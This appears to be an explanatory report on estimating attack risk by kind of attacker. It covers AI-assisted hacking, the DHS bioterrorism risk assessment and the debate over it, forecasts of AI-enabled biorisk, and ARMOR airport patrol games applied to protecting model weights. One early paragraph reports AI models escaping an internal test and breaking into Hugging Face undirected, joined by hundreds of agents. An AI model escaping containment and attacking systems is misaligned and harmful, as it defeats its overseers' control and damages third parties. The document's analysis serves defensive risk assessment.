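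The sample of 832 accounts supports the same conclusion. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the possible harm. An attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it explained about 8% of the variation. The real link could be stronger, because if investigators mostly notice unskilled people when they do something alarming, those in the sample will look more dangerous than unskilled people in general. The score also measures how much attention a case deserves, not how often attackers succeed.

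Anthropic's evidence is stronger for the middle capability tiers than for the top. It shows individuals doing work that until recently took a team, but its hacking cases relied on familiar kinds of attack. A state's most advanced operations may look quite different and may never appear in a developer's records.

Risk calculations can also be wrong when attackers move between tiers. Suppose 1,000 individuals and 100 teams each attack once a year, with individuals succeeding once in 1,000 attempts and teams once in 20. Suppose AI then makes 50 of the individuals as effective as teams.

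| | Successes by individuals | Successes by teams | Total | Teams' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 5 | 6 | 83% |
| With AI, sorted by staff and money | 3.45 | 5 | 8.45 | 59% |
| With AI, sorted by ability | 0.95 | 7.5 | 8.45 | 89% |

Both ways of sorting attackers give the right total, although they differ on which tier is the greater danger. Combining a new count of attackers, sorted by staff and money, with success rates from before AI gives six successes, which is 29% below the true total. Past incidents cannot correct this error, because the 50 people who are now dangerous were mostly failing when investigators collected the records. Old counts can also overstate a tier's danger, as they would for the individuals who wrote the early computer worms.

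Some attackers now fit no tier. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Perrigo reports that nobody at OpenAI had directed them and that staff did not notice for several days. METR later found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack. An incident database could count this as one attacker or as 700, or classify it as an accident, since OpenAI did not intend to attack anyone.

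## Estimates of biological attack by kind of perpetrator

Biological attacks are much rarer than cyberattacks, so there are even fewer past cases to sort by tier. Estimates of whether the next attacker will be an amateur, a scientist or a government must therefore rely on expert judgement or a mathematical model. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) combined the two in a 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment, which started a long argument about whether experts can usefully put a fixed probability on what an intelligent attacker will decide to do.

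### Seventeen stages of an attack

DHS wanted to rank 28 biological agents (germs and toxins an attacker might use) by the expected deaths from each. It used an *event tree*, a diagram that branches wherever an attack could unfold in more than one way. Every branch has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that scenario. Suppose a terrorist group has a 20% chance of choosing a certain type of target, a 10% chance of then choosing a certain agent, and a 50% chance of then escaping the police. The chance of that path is 1%. If the attack would kill 1,000 people, the path adds 10 expected deaths.

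The real tree had 17 stages, according to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, part of an expert committee's 2008 review. The first stage set how often a terrorist group would start an attack, the second the type of target and the third the agent. Later stages covered obtaining, producing and moving the agent. The attacker decided what happened in 12 stages, and the authorities had a chance to detect or stop the attack in the other five. The tree for a single agent could in theory have 350 million paths, built from about 5,400 probabilities.

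Groups of experts agreed on an average for each probability, usually with a range around it. The committee understood that most of these experts came from Battelle Memorial Institute, DHS's contractor. DHS says that intelligence analysts supplied the probabilities for terrorists' decisions. A computer then drew 500 sets of probabilities for each agent and calculated the expected deaths for each set.

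The committee thought the ranges were a needless complication, because an expert who considers 10% and 30% equally likely can answer 20% without changing the overall chance of each outcome. This is true only if errors at different stages are unrelated. If the chances of passing two stages are either both 10% or both 30%, with equal probability, the average chance of passing both is 5%, not the 4% that multiplying 20% by 20% gives.

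The committee also found a mistake in the formula for repeated attacks. If a group that has succeeded once has a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack, it would carry out ten attacks on average before someone stopped it. The assessment's formula gave 1.25, and a corrected version that the committee later received gave 91. DHS replied that only one of the errors the committee alleged was real, and that it had not affected the results.

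DHS presented the results as relative risks that added up to 1 across the 28 agents, without giving the total. Readers could tell which agents contributed most to the risk, but not how many deaths to expect each year. The committee pointed out that none of the published figures would change if better detection and quarantine cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds.

The assessment gave even less information about attackers. Many of the later probabilities in its tree could vary with the outcome of the first stage, so the tree could reflect some differences between terrorist groups. But the main result was a ranking of biological agents, with all attackers combined.

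### An attacker who can change plans

The committee's most serious objection was to the 12 stages in which the attacker decides. Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist can look for weak points, watch what the authorities prepare for and do something else. The National Research Council, the part of the National Academies that ran the review, concluded that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts should describe the attacker's goals, resources and options, then work out which option looks best to the attacker.

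The 2006 assessment did not link the probability that a terrorist would choose an agent to the consequences of using it. If scientists discovered that one agent was far deadlier than anyone had thought, the expected deaths from its use would rise, but the probability of a terrorist choosing it would stay where the experts had put it. Similarly, if the government stockpiled a treatment for the most worrying agent, the assessment would count the lives saved in attacks with that agent but would not account for attackers who switched to another.

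The committee suggested three replacements, including a model in which the defender invests first, the attacker picks the best response, and the defender then reacts to the attack. It also told DHS to drop the first stage, the frequency of attack. The assessment would then have estimated the harm if someone attacks, much as nuclear engineers do when they set the chance of attack to 1. The committee said nobody should use the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected the faults.

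DHS (2008) rejected that advice in a rebuttal written after seeing a draft of the review. DHS said the intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' goals and decisions before giving their probabilities, so the numbers already accounted for an intelligent adversary. It also thought the committee's models made terrorists too clever, because an attacker who always picks the deadliest option has to know which option that is. DHS said that even the US government could not always tell after a decade of work on such predictions. It added that the models needed data on the consequences as terrorists perceived them, and that no such data existed.

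DHS was right that an all-knowing attacker is unrealistic. The committee described the results of its approach as conservative, meaning they would tend to overstate the risk, so they can't be treated as probabilities. But analysts who consider a terrorist's goals before answering still give one fixed answer, based on what they expect under the defences they had in mind. A government choosing between defences needs a separate answer for each.

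Comparing ten possible defences could require estimating up to 54,000 probabilities for each agent, because each defence could need its own set of about 5,400. Modelling the attacker's decision avoids most of this work because the model can use the same goals and options for every defence, though somebody still has to estimate the goals.

### Probabilities that depend on what the analyst knows

The argument continued in the journal *Risk Analysis*, where Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended elicited probabilities in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). One of the four, Steve Bennett, had managed the assessment at DHS. Ezell and his colleagues argued that every probability, whether of a terrorist attack or an engineering failure, is conditional on what the person giving it currently knows. In their view, an estimate of a terrorist's choice summarizes present knowledge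 and is useful as a first indication of risk, which analysts revise as they learn more.

Gerald Brown, a member of the National Research Council's committee, and the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox answered them in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They gave small invented examples in which sensible experts produce bad advice. In one, the attacker learns how the defender has ranked five possible attacks and avoids the top two, where the defences will be strongest, so the attacks that the experts called most likely never happen. In another, an attacker who doesn't know what will work copies whichever attack the defender ranks as most likely to succeed. A random ranking would have been just as accurate, because the attacker would have followed that too.

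Keeping the ranking secret would prevent both problems, but an expert could still mispredict the attacker's choice because the attacker may know more. In one example, an attacker can use plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or from each plan to 200,000. An expert who knows only the two success rates will expect plan B and defend against it, but the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether a plan will work. The table is derived from Brown and Cox's figures.

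| What the attacker can check first | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B | Expected deaths, defending against B only | Expected deaths, defending partly against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether either will work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The expert has the same information in all three rows, but defending only against B is best in the first and worse in the other two. Brown and Cox recommend a defence that does tolerably well in every case the defender cannot rule out, which here means protecting partly against both.

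They also describe the last row as the lowest risk, because the attacker gives up 28% of the time. That row has the fewest attacks, but every one succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker can check nothing. Measuring the threat by the number of attempts would therefore make the better-informed attacker seem less dangerous.

### When mixing tiers reverses the answer

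In one of Brown and Cox's examples, a defender has records of two types of attack and can improve its defences against only one of them. The attackers include two tiers, trained "elite" members and "ordinary" ones, but the records do not distinguish between the tiers.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
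| Everyone, as the defender sees it | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

Both kinds of attacker succeed almost twice as often with B as with A. The overall rates in the bottom row make the defender look four times as vulnerable to A only because nearly all the elite attackers have been using A. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

If the defender blocked A, everybody moved to B, and each group kept its own success rate, successful attacks would rise from 615 to about 1,030. An analyst would hesitate to rely on only 11 elite attacks, but wouldn't notice how small that sample is without separating the tiers. This is a strong reason to estimate success rates by tier, even when the number of attackers in each tier is unknown.

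Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, had already criticised the formula that Ezell and colleagues used. He argued, among other things, that it leaves out correlations between its terms and so can rank risks in the wrong order. For example, suppose one site is always 50% vulnerable, while another is 80% vulnerable on half of all days and safe on the rest. An attacker has a 10% chance of attacking each site, but waits for a weak day at the second. Multiplying by average vulnerability gives risks of 5% and 4%, but the true risks are 5% and 8%. Cox preferred models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response before choosing a defence (quoted in SecurityInfoWatch, *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*).

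In a letter to the journal, Ezell called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have. If only the attackers know which of their members are elite, analysts cannot work this out by thinking carefully about terrorists.

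The two sides were partly answering different questions. An elicited probability can accurately summarise what the defender believes, as Ezell and colleagues said, and still be a poor basis for choosing a defence. Brown and Cox's examples show that this can happen, but not how often, because they invented the numbers. Their proposed alternative also needs judgement, because someone has to decide which possibilities to protect against. Protecting against every imaginable attacker would spread the money too thinly, and leaving out the unlikely ones means estimating probabilities again.

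### Amateurs, scientists and governments

Neither side of that debate estimated which kind of attacker is most likely to cause a biological disaster. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) presents a model for answering that question, and its subtitle names biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments. In the model, an actor must succeed at every one of a number of independent steps to cause a disaster.

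The model makes two assumptions about an actor's power, meaning its overall resources and ability. First, the number of actors falls as power rises, following a power law. For example, there might be a hundred times fewer actors for every hundredfold increase in power. Second, the chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, which stays close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near 100% for the strongest.

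Invented numbers make the result easier to see. Suppose there are 10,000 amateurs with a power of 1, 100 trained scientists with a power of 100, and one government with a power of 10,000. One simple formula gives an S-shaped curve when power is plotted on a scale of 1, 10, 100 and so on:

**chance of passing one step = power ÷ (power + 100)**

An amateur then has about a 1% chance of passing each step, a scientist 50% and the government 99%. If everyone tries once:

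**expected disasters from a group = number of actors × (chance of passing one step)^(number of steps)**

| Steps needed | Amateurs' share | Scientists' share | Government's share | Expected disasters in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 33% | 1% | 150 |
| 2 | 4% | 93% | 4% | 27 |
| 5 | 0% | 77% | 23% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0% | 10% | 90% | 1.0 |

Each group is the most likely culprit for some number of steps. With only one step, it is amateurs, because there are so many of them. With ten steps, a scientist has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing them all, and the government accounts for 90% of the expected disasters. Sandberg and Nelson found the same general pattern. In their model, the culprit is probably a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, however, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits.

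The government's 90% is its share of disasters that have happened. Between one step and ten, the government's own expected disasters fall slightly, from 0.99 to 0.91, but its share rises because everyone else's fall much more. If AI removed steps, the reverse could happen, and governments would make up a smaller share of the danger while being just as dangerous as before.

Sandberg and Nelson also considered steps of unequal difficulty and found that the hardest step matters most. If an amateur has a 95% chance of passing each of nine steps and a 1% chance of passing the tenth, the overall chance of success is 0.63%. Making the nine easy steps certain would raise it to 1%, while a 10% chance of passing the hard step would raise it to 6.3%. A test of how much AI helps with the easy steps would therefore reveal little about the risk, even if the gains were large.

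### How fragile the shares are

The shares depend heavily on the table's simplifying assumptions, including that everyone is equally likely to try. If the government were only a hundredth as likely to try as a scientist, the scientists' share with ten steps would rise from 10% to 92%. Willingness to try can't be inferred from the shape of the power curve, and estimates of it for a single cyber tier ranged from 4% to 90%.

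The table gives each actor one chance at each step, but someone who fails may be able to try again. With three independent tries at each step, a scientist's chance of passing it rises from 50% to 87.5%. About a quarter of the scientists would then get through all ten steps, instead of fewer than 1 in 1,000, and scientists would cause about 96% of the expected disasters.

The steps may not be independent either. A scientist who passes the first five is probably more able than the average scientist, and so has a better chance of passing the next five. Treating the steps as independent underestimates the chance that an unusually able member of a large group completes them all. GovAI's worm estimate had the same problem because it treated everyone in a tier as equally capable.

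Finally, the table counts every disaster as equally bad. A government might do far more damage than an amateur, or it might choose a weapon it can control and do less. Despite these limits, the model is useful because it shows that a claim such as "states are the main danger" depends on the number of hard steps, so anyone who makes it should be able to say how many there are.

### A forecast of human-caused epidemics

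The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, published a larger study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). In it, 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. More than three-quarters of the specialists had doctorates, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

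The specialists and superforecasters estimated the overall risk and the risk in each of 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a given level of ability. In the most discussed scenario, AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The table gives the specialists' median estimates, and the superforecasters' were similar.

| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
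|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a certain virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are measures against jailbreaks, a requirement to keep the most advanced models' weights private, and a legal duty for companies that make genetic material to screen customers and orders. The specialists thought these together would remove about 90% of the increase, but they had not seen the policy tried. Part of it is also not in place, since anyone can download models that are only some months behind the best.

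A government with its own laboratories and AI developers could get around all these safeguards. If the specialists expected the safeguards to cancel almost the whole increase, they presumably thought the increase would come mostly from people who depend on public models and commercial suppliers. That fits the scenario, which is about non-experts.

It will take a very long time to learn from experience whether 0.3% or 1.5% is the better estimate. The chance of going 50 years without such an epidemic is 86% at 0.3% a year and 47% at 1.5%, so going that long without one would be unsurprising either way.

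### The condition came true early

The forecasts of AI's abilities were easier to check, and they were badly wrong. Most respondents thought AI would not match the best virologists on the test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, months after the survey. AI had probably also reached a second listed ability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

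The 1.5% estimate was for a world in which AI reached that level by early 2026. The institute has since run a related survey on Active Site's laboratory trial, and for it Parry and colleagues asked 77 people about the risk in 2028. The median answer was again 0.3% rather than 1.5%, even though o3 had passed the test and the new question was slightly broader, because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

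This may be because the second panel had a different mix of people, or because they expected companies' safeguards to work. Respondents in the first survey may also have seen the test as a sign of much faster progress in everything else, then found it less impressive once a model had passed it. Whatever the reason, the fivefold increase is a poor guide to what forecasters believe now that the condition has been met.

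The estimates behind the median also varied widely. In the second survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Three months later, Parry and colleagues showed 65 of the respondents the results of the trial, in which AI had not significantly helped novices. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

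Their answers also became much more alike, but not necessarily more accurate. They had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, and people often move towards a group's opinion even when it is wrong. A better sign is that the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately also gave lower estimates of the risk, with a median of 0.18% before they saw the results and 0.10% afterwards.

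This is the closest thing to a 2026 follow-up. It did not repeat the original 13 scenarios, so it can't show how the estimate for each would have changed.

### One number for every perpetrator

Neither survey breaks down its headline figures by tier. The second survey's figures also cover more than attacks, because its definition of "human-caused" includes accidents such as laboratory leaks. A respondent who worried only about accidents and another who worried only about terrorists could both answer 0.3%.

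The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is just as hard to interpret. If it came entirely from novices, and they accounted for 0.01 percentage points of the original 0.3%, the risk from novices would have grown about 120-fold. If it affected every kind of perpetrator equally, the risk from each would have grown fivefold. The first case would be a reason to concentrate on safeguards against amateurs, but in the second those safeguards would leave most of the risk in place.

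Parry and colleagues' results allow a rough guess at the split. They asked respondents to imagine future trials in which different percentages of novices completed the core laboratory tasks. Their median risk estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. These three points lie almost on a straight line, and extending the line to a trial in which no novices succeed gives about 0.19%.

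On that reading, nearly two-thirds of the 0.3% would come from accidents, states and trained scientists rather than from novices. If half of novices could do the work, novices would account for about 85% of the total. These shares are only inferred from medians, and the respondents may have assumed that a model good enough to help so many novices would also help experts. But no direct question in either survey gives as detailed a breakdown.

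Other people have offered breakdowns without a survey. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes most of the risk to attackers with few resources. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because the technology is difficult, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology became easy. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, a proposed way to turn tests of AI models into a measure of real-world risk, also starts from the help that models could give novices outside governments.

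Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson say that AI companies and those around them focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and leave states and organised groups "dangerously under-examined". Mauroni quotes them in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

Under Nelson's own model with Sandberg, both views could be right at different times. The few powerful actors deserve most of the attention, as Hersman and Nelson say, if an attack still takes many hard steps, but the many weakly equipped people described in the forum post become the greater worry if AI makes most of those steps easy. The two sides could test part of their disagreement by listing the steps and measuring how many of them people at each skill level can complete with AI, though they would still have to estimate how many of those people would try.

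## Airport patrols planned against several types of attacker

Critics of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment wanted analysts to work out what an attacker would choose, instead of assigning each choice a fixed probability. In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program built on that idea, to decide where to put road checkpoints and, later, dog patrols. ARMOR calculated how several types of attacker would respond to each possible plan. It still needed a probability for each type of attacker, but not a probability that a terrorist would pick a particular terminal.

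### Committing to a random plan

ARMOR models security as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player, here the defender, commits to a strategy, and the other sees it and then chooses its best response. Police cannot guard every road, and an attacker who watches a fixed rota for long enough will learn when a road is unguarded. The police therefore commit to a random plan, such as guarding road A on 70% of days and road B on the rest. In the game, the attacker learns the percentages but not where the police will be on a given day.

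Letting the attacker see the plan can help the defender. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) gives a small game in which the first player gets 2 points if both players move at once. If the first player instead commits openly to tossing a coin between two actions, the second player does better by changing its move, and the first player gets 3.5 points on average.

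The *Bayesian* version of the game has several types of attacker. The economist John Harsanyi introduced types in this sense in a three-part paper of 1967–68, to analyse games whose players do not know what the others want. In his model, chance first picks each player's type from a known distribution. Each player then learns its own type but knows only the probabilities of the others' types.

A type in this sense is a table of payoffs, which lists what an attacker gains or loses at each target if the police are there and if they are not. Two criminal groups with the same staff and money are different types if they want different things, so one attacker tier can contain several types. The defender looks for the plan with the lowest expected loss:

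**expected loss = sum over types of (probability of the type × expected loss when that type responds in its own best way)**

### One patrol and two targets

In an invented example, one patrol covers target 1 with probability *c* and target 2 the rest of the time. An attack succeeds only if the patrol is at the other target. An opportunist values target 1 at 1 and target 2 at 3, while a state values target 1 at 3 and target 2 at 1. The defender loses 1 if an opportunist succeeds and 10 if a state does.

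An attack on target 1 succeeds with probability 1 − *c*, and an attack on target 2 with probability *c*. The opportunist can expect 1 − *c* from target 1 and 3*c* from target 2, so it prefers target 2 whenever *c* is above 0.25. The state can expect 3(1 − *c*) from target 1 and *c* from target 2, so it prefers target 1 whenever *c* is below 0.75. Between those two values the attackers go to different targets. If *p* is the probability that the attacker is an opportunist:

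**expected loss = p × c + 10 × (1 − p) × (1 − c)**

This is a straight line in *c*, so the loss is lowest at one end of the range, either 0.25 or 0.75. Outside the range both types attack the same target, and each succeeds more than 75% of the time, which is worse for the defender. At exactly 0.75 the state is indifferent between the targets, and the usual convention is to assume it picks the one that is better for the defender. This assumption makes little difference, because the defender could set *c* to 0.749, which would make the state prefer target 1 and raise the loss only slightly.

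The table gives the expected loss for both ends of the range and for an even split.

| Probability of an opportunist | Target 1 covered 75% of the time | Covered 50% | Covered 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **1.625** | 2.75 | 3.875 |
| 0.8 | **1.1** | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | **0.925** | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| 0.95 | 0.838 | 0.725 | **0.613** |

The best patrol covers target 1 three-quarters of the time if the opportunist's probability is below 10/11, or about 0.91, and a quarter of the time if it is above that. Suppose one expert thinks half of all attackers are states and another thinks only a tenth are. They should choose the same patrol, even though their estimates give expected losses of 1.625 and 0.925. A rough probability distribution can therefore be enough to choose a patrol even when it is too rough to show how large the risk is.

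The switch comes at 10/11 because a successful state does ten times the damage of a successful opportunist. The plan aimed at the state is best when the state's probability times its damage exceeds the same product for the opportunist. In the earlier example of weight theft, amateurs made 1,000 attempts for each attempt by a state, so the plan aimed at the state would be best only if a successful state did more than 1,000 times the damage of a successful amateur. A planner who is unsure whether the damage ratio is 100 or 10,000 would not know which plan to choose.

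### How ARMOR worked

*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes a much larger version of this game. With several dog teams to assign among eight terminals, the police had up to 784 possible actions. The types of attacker differed in their capabilities, finances and planning constraints. The police kept the number of types secret but wanted the program to handle at least four.

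Earlier methods for solving such games first merged all the types into a single attacker, with a separate action for every combination of the types' choices. Four types each choosing among eight terminals produce 8⁴ = 4,096 actions. Paruchuri and colleagues noticed that the types do not affect one another, so each type's best response can be computed separately. Their algorithm, DOBSS, gives the same answer with only 32 yes-or-no variables, one for each pair of type and terminal.

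DOBSS solved the dog patrol problem with four attacker types within 80 seconds, while Pita and colleagues found that an older method could not handle more than two types in 20 minutes. The worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of types. According to *Catcher-Evader Games* (2016), later researchers found faster ways to represent large security games but mostly dropped attacker types in the process.

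Once ARMOR had its percentages, it drew a schedule at random and showed it to the police, who could require or forbid particular checkpoints. Frequent changes would have undone the randomness, so ARMOR warned them when they overrode a high-probability choice.

### Where the numbers came from

Security experts supplied the formulas for the payoffs, according to *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* (Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, 2012). The formulas are secret, but they are based on such things as passenger numbers, the cost of the buildings and the publicity an attacker would gain. The experts also supplied the attackers' payoffs, so these were the defenders' estimates of what terrorists and criminals want.

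A related program for US air marshals needed payoffs for thousands of flights. In one test, entering them all by hand would have taken 10,284 numbers for a week of flights. The developers cut this to 114 by asking for values for general features of flights and combining them. This method drew on the threat, vulnerability and consequence model that Cox had criticised. The game therefore fixed one weakness of that model, its assumption that attackers never adapt, but still took some of its inputs from the model.

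Pita and colleagues assume that the police know the probability of each attacker type in advance, and do not explain where these probabilities come from. They give a 20% chance of a well-financed attacker and an 80% chance of an amateur as an example rather than an estimate.

These probabilities cover everyone who might attack, because each game has exactly one potential attacker, who may decide to stay away. The share of attempts from each type is a result of the calculation. In a test with two checkpoints and two types, one type always stayed away, so every attack would have come from the other even if the first had made up 90% of potential attackers. Someone who estimated the probabilities by counting past attacks would leave out everyone whom the old patrols had deterred.

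Ordóñez and colleagues did use counts in a study of street crime in Santiago, Chile. They sorted the crimes in two years of police reports into nine types with a clustering algorithm, then set each type's probability to its frequency, giving recent crimes more weight. The mix changed a lot over the day, with one type making up 38% of crimes between midnight and 7 a.m. and none between 3 p.m. and 6 p.m. They estimated a criminal's gain from the average amount stolen, and the cost of being caught from the earnings lost while in prison.

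The count is a much firmer basis than an assumption, because anyone with the police data could repeat it. But the figures are shares of reported crimes, not of criminals, and they may change when the patrols change.

### Did the patrols work?

In Pita and colleagues' tests, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR did better than six teams that chose terminals at random. On one Friday, the three teams scored 1.37 and the six scored −1.47. These scores use the same payoffs that ARMOR used to make its plan, so they show how much the plan gains if the experts' payoffs are right, but they are not evidence that those payoffs are right.

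Much as in the two-target example, the program's plan for a game with two attacker types and two checkpoints stayed the same while the probability of one type varied from 0.1 to 0.9. If the real game was similar, the police could have been badly wrong about the mix of attackers without making a worse plan.

*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports other evidence, from a computer game in which volunteers tried to steal treasure guarded by pirates. The pirates' guard duties were planned either by ARMOR's method or uniformly at random. ARMOR's plans did better in every version of the game, including those in which players could not observe the defence beforehand. The volunteers were paid for playing well, but they were not actual terrorists, and the experimenters told them what each target was worth. The experiment therefore tested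 how people respond to known payoffs, but not whether the airport's payoffs were accurate.

At the airport, seven checkpoint stops found firearms in January 2009, including 22 guns in one stop. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive. Nobody knows how many weapons got through, and few people who carry a gun to an airport are planning to attack it. The police also changed more than their scheduling method when they adopted ARMOR. Before, they ran one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order and left it in place all day. Afterwards, a larger budget let them run several at once and move them during the day.

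The patrols were meant mainly to discourage attacks, and there is generally no way to measure directly how many they prevented. A year without an attack could mean that the patrols worked or that nobody was planning one. So even years of use at the airport can't confirm the probabilities assigned to the attacker types.

### When nobody trusts the distribution

The simplest precaution is *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing an input and checking whether the plan changes. It takes almost no effort, but it only shows whether an uncertain number matters. If the experts in the example thought the opportunist's probability was somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95, the analysis would show that the plan changes within that range, but not which plan to use.

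They could then plan for the least favourable value in that interval. Covering target 1 75% of the time loses at most about 1.01, while covering it 25% of the time could lose 1.34, so the first plan is safer. However, it incurs an extra loss of 0.225 if the true probability is 0.95. Planners also need a reason to believe the ends of the interval, which may be no easier to defend than a single number.

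A more cautious planner could ignore the probabilities and prepare for whichever type of attacker does the most damage. In the example, this again means covering target 1 for 75% of the time, with an expected loss of no more than 2.5 even if every attacker is a state. This plan has the same drawback as planning for one specified attacker. If 99% of attackers were opportunists, the average loss would be 0.77, compared with 0.32 under the best plan.

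None of these methods protects against a mistake about what the attackers want. A plan that works despite large errors in the type probabilities can still fail because of a 10% error in one payoff. At 75% coverage the state is almost indifferent between the targets, so if it valued target 2 at 1.1 instead of 1, it would attack target 2 and succeed 75% of the time. If the probability of an opportunist is 0.8, the expected loss would then rise from 1.1 to 2.1.

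It helps to move away from the tie. With 70% coverage, the expected loss is 1.16, slightly above the minimum, and the state keeps attacking target 1 unless it values target 2 at more than about 1.29. Taylor and colleagues tested ARMOR by quadrupling the police's loss from a successful attack, and the plans hardly changed. But they didn't vary the attackers' own payoffs, which determine where the attackers strike.

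A planner who knows nothing about the attackers' preferences could cover each target half the time, so that any attack has a 50% chance of success. This holds whatever the attackers' payoffs are, but the plan ignores anything the defender does know. In the example with equal numbers of each type, the loss rises from 1.625 to 2.75. Ordóñez and colleagues found a larger increase in Santiago, where a worst-case plan had roughly three to ten times the expected loss of the Stackelberg plan, depending on the time of day. That comparison again assumes that the payoffs they used were right.

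*Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) cites methods that handle several kinds of uncertainty at once, and others that replace a short list of attacker types with a continuous range of payoffs. A continuous range avoids arbitrary boundaries between types, but someone still has to choose its shape.

*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) instead uses risk measures that can give bad outcomes more weight than a plain average does, and tests them on a game of wildlife patrols. When 95% of attackers are opportunists, for instance, the plan with the lower average loss has a 3.75% chance of letting a state succeed, and the other plan has a 1.25% chance. A defender who could not survive a loss of 10 might reasonably choose the plan with the lower chance. This method still uses a probability distribution over attackers, and it also requires a judgement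 about how much extra weight a disaster deserves.

### Why stolen weights are a harder case

The two targets could stand for two routes to a company's model weights, such as hacking a server and recruiting an employee, with one team of investigators to cover both. The same calculation would apply, but the company would know much less than an airport or a city police force.

An AI company protecting its weights has no equivalent of Santiago's two years of crime reports. A defender can learn from repeated attacks which types of attacker it faces, and *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) studies defenders who meet a new draw of attackers in every round. But a company that detects one serious attempt to steal its weights every few years would learn very slowly, and one theft might do most of the damage before the company had learnt anything.

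The payoffs are also unclear. A company can estimate what a theft would cost it in lost sales, but it can't easily tell what a foreign government would gain or how much that government fears being caught.

Thieves may also be unable to see the defence. Anyone can drive past an airport checkpoint, but a company can hide which logs its investigators read. *Catcher-Evader Games* suggests that a Stackelberg game suits attackers who can learn the plan by watching it repeatedly. For attackers who can't, a *Nash equilibrium* may be more suitable. This is a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

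In the example, when the probability of an opportunist is 0.8, the patrol still covers target 1 three-quarters of the time in equilibrium. But the defender can no longer draw the state to target 1 by visibly guarding it a little less. The state attacks target 2 three times in ten, and the expected loss is 1.4 instead of 1.1. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proved that the two approaches give the defender the same plan in a class of games that includes ARMOR. With several attacker types, the plans generally differ, according to *Catcher-Evader Games*.

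Real thieves probably fall somewhere in between. An employee may know a good deal about the company's monitoring, and an outside hacker may know almost nothing. How much an attacker knows about the defenses would then be one more thing that varies by type.

Many protections for weights, such as encryption, are also always on, so there is nothing to randomise. The game is more useful for deciding how to use people's limited time, for example which staff accounts to audit or which suppliers to inspect.

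### Security games for AI in 2026

Researchers have used these games to protect machine-learning systems since at least *EI-MTD* (2020), which proposed a Bayesian Stackelberg game with several attacker types to defend models against misleading inputs. The 2026 applications below cover more of an AI company's work, but none deals with the theft of weights.

In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), including ARMOR co-developer Milind Tambe, propose three uses for this approach in AI safety. The first is checking the human feedback that companies use to train models, since an attacker who corrupts 1–5% of it can noticeably change a model's behaviour. The second is deciding which subjects human reviewers should test most heavily, and the third is deciding which model to trust with which task. In these two, the "attacker" can be a worst-case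 failure instead of a person.

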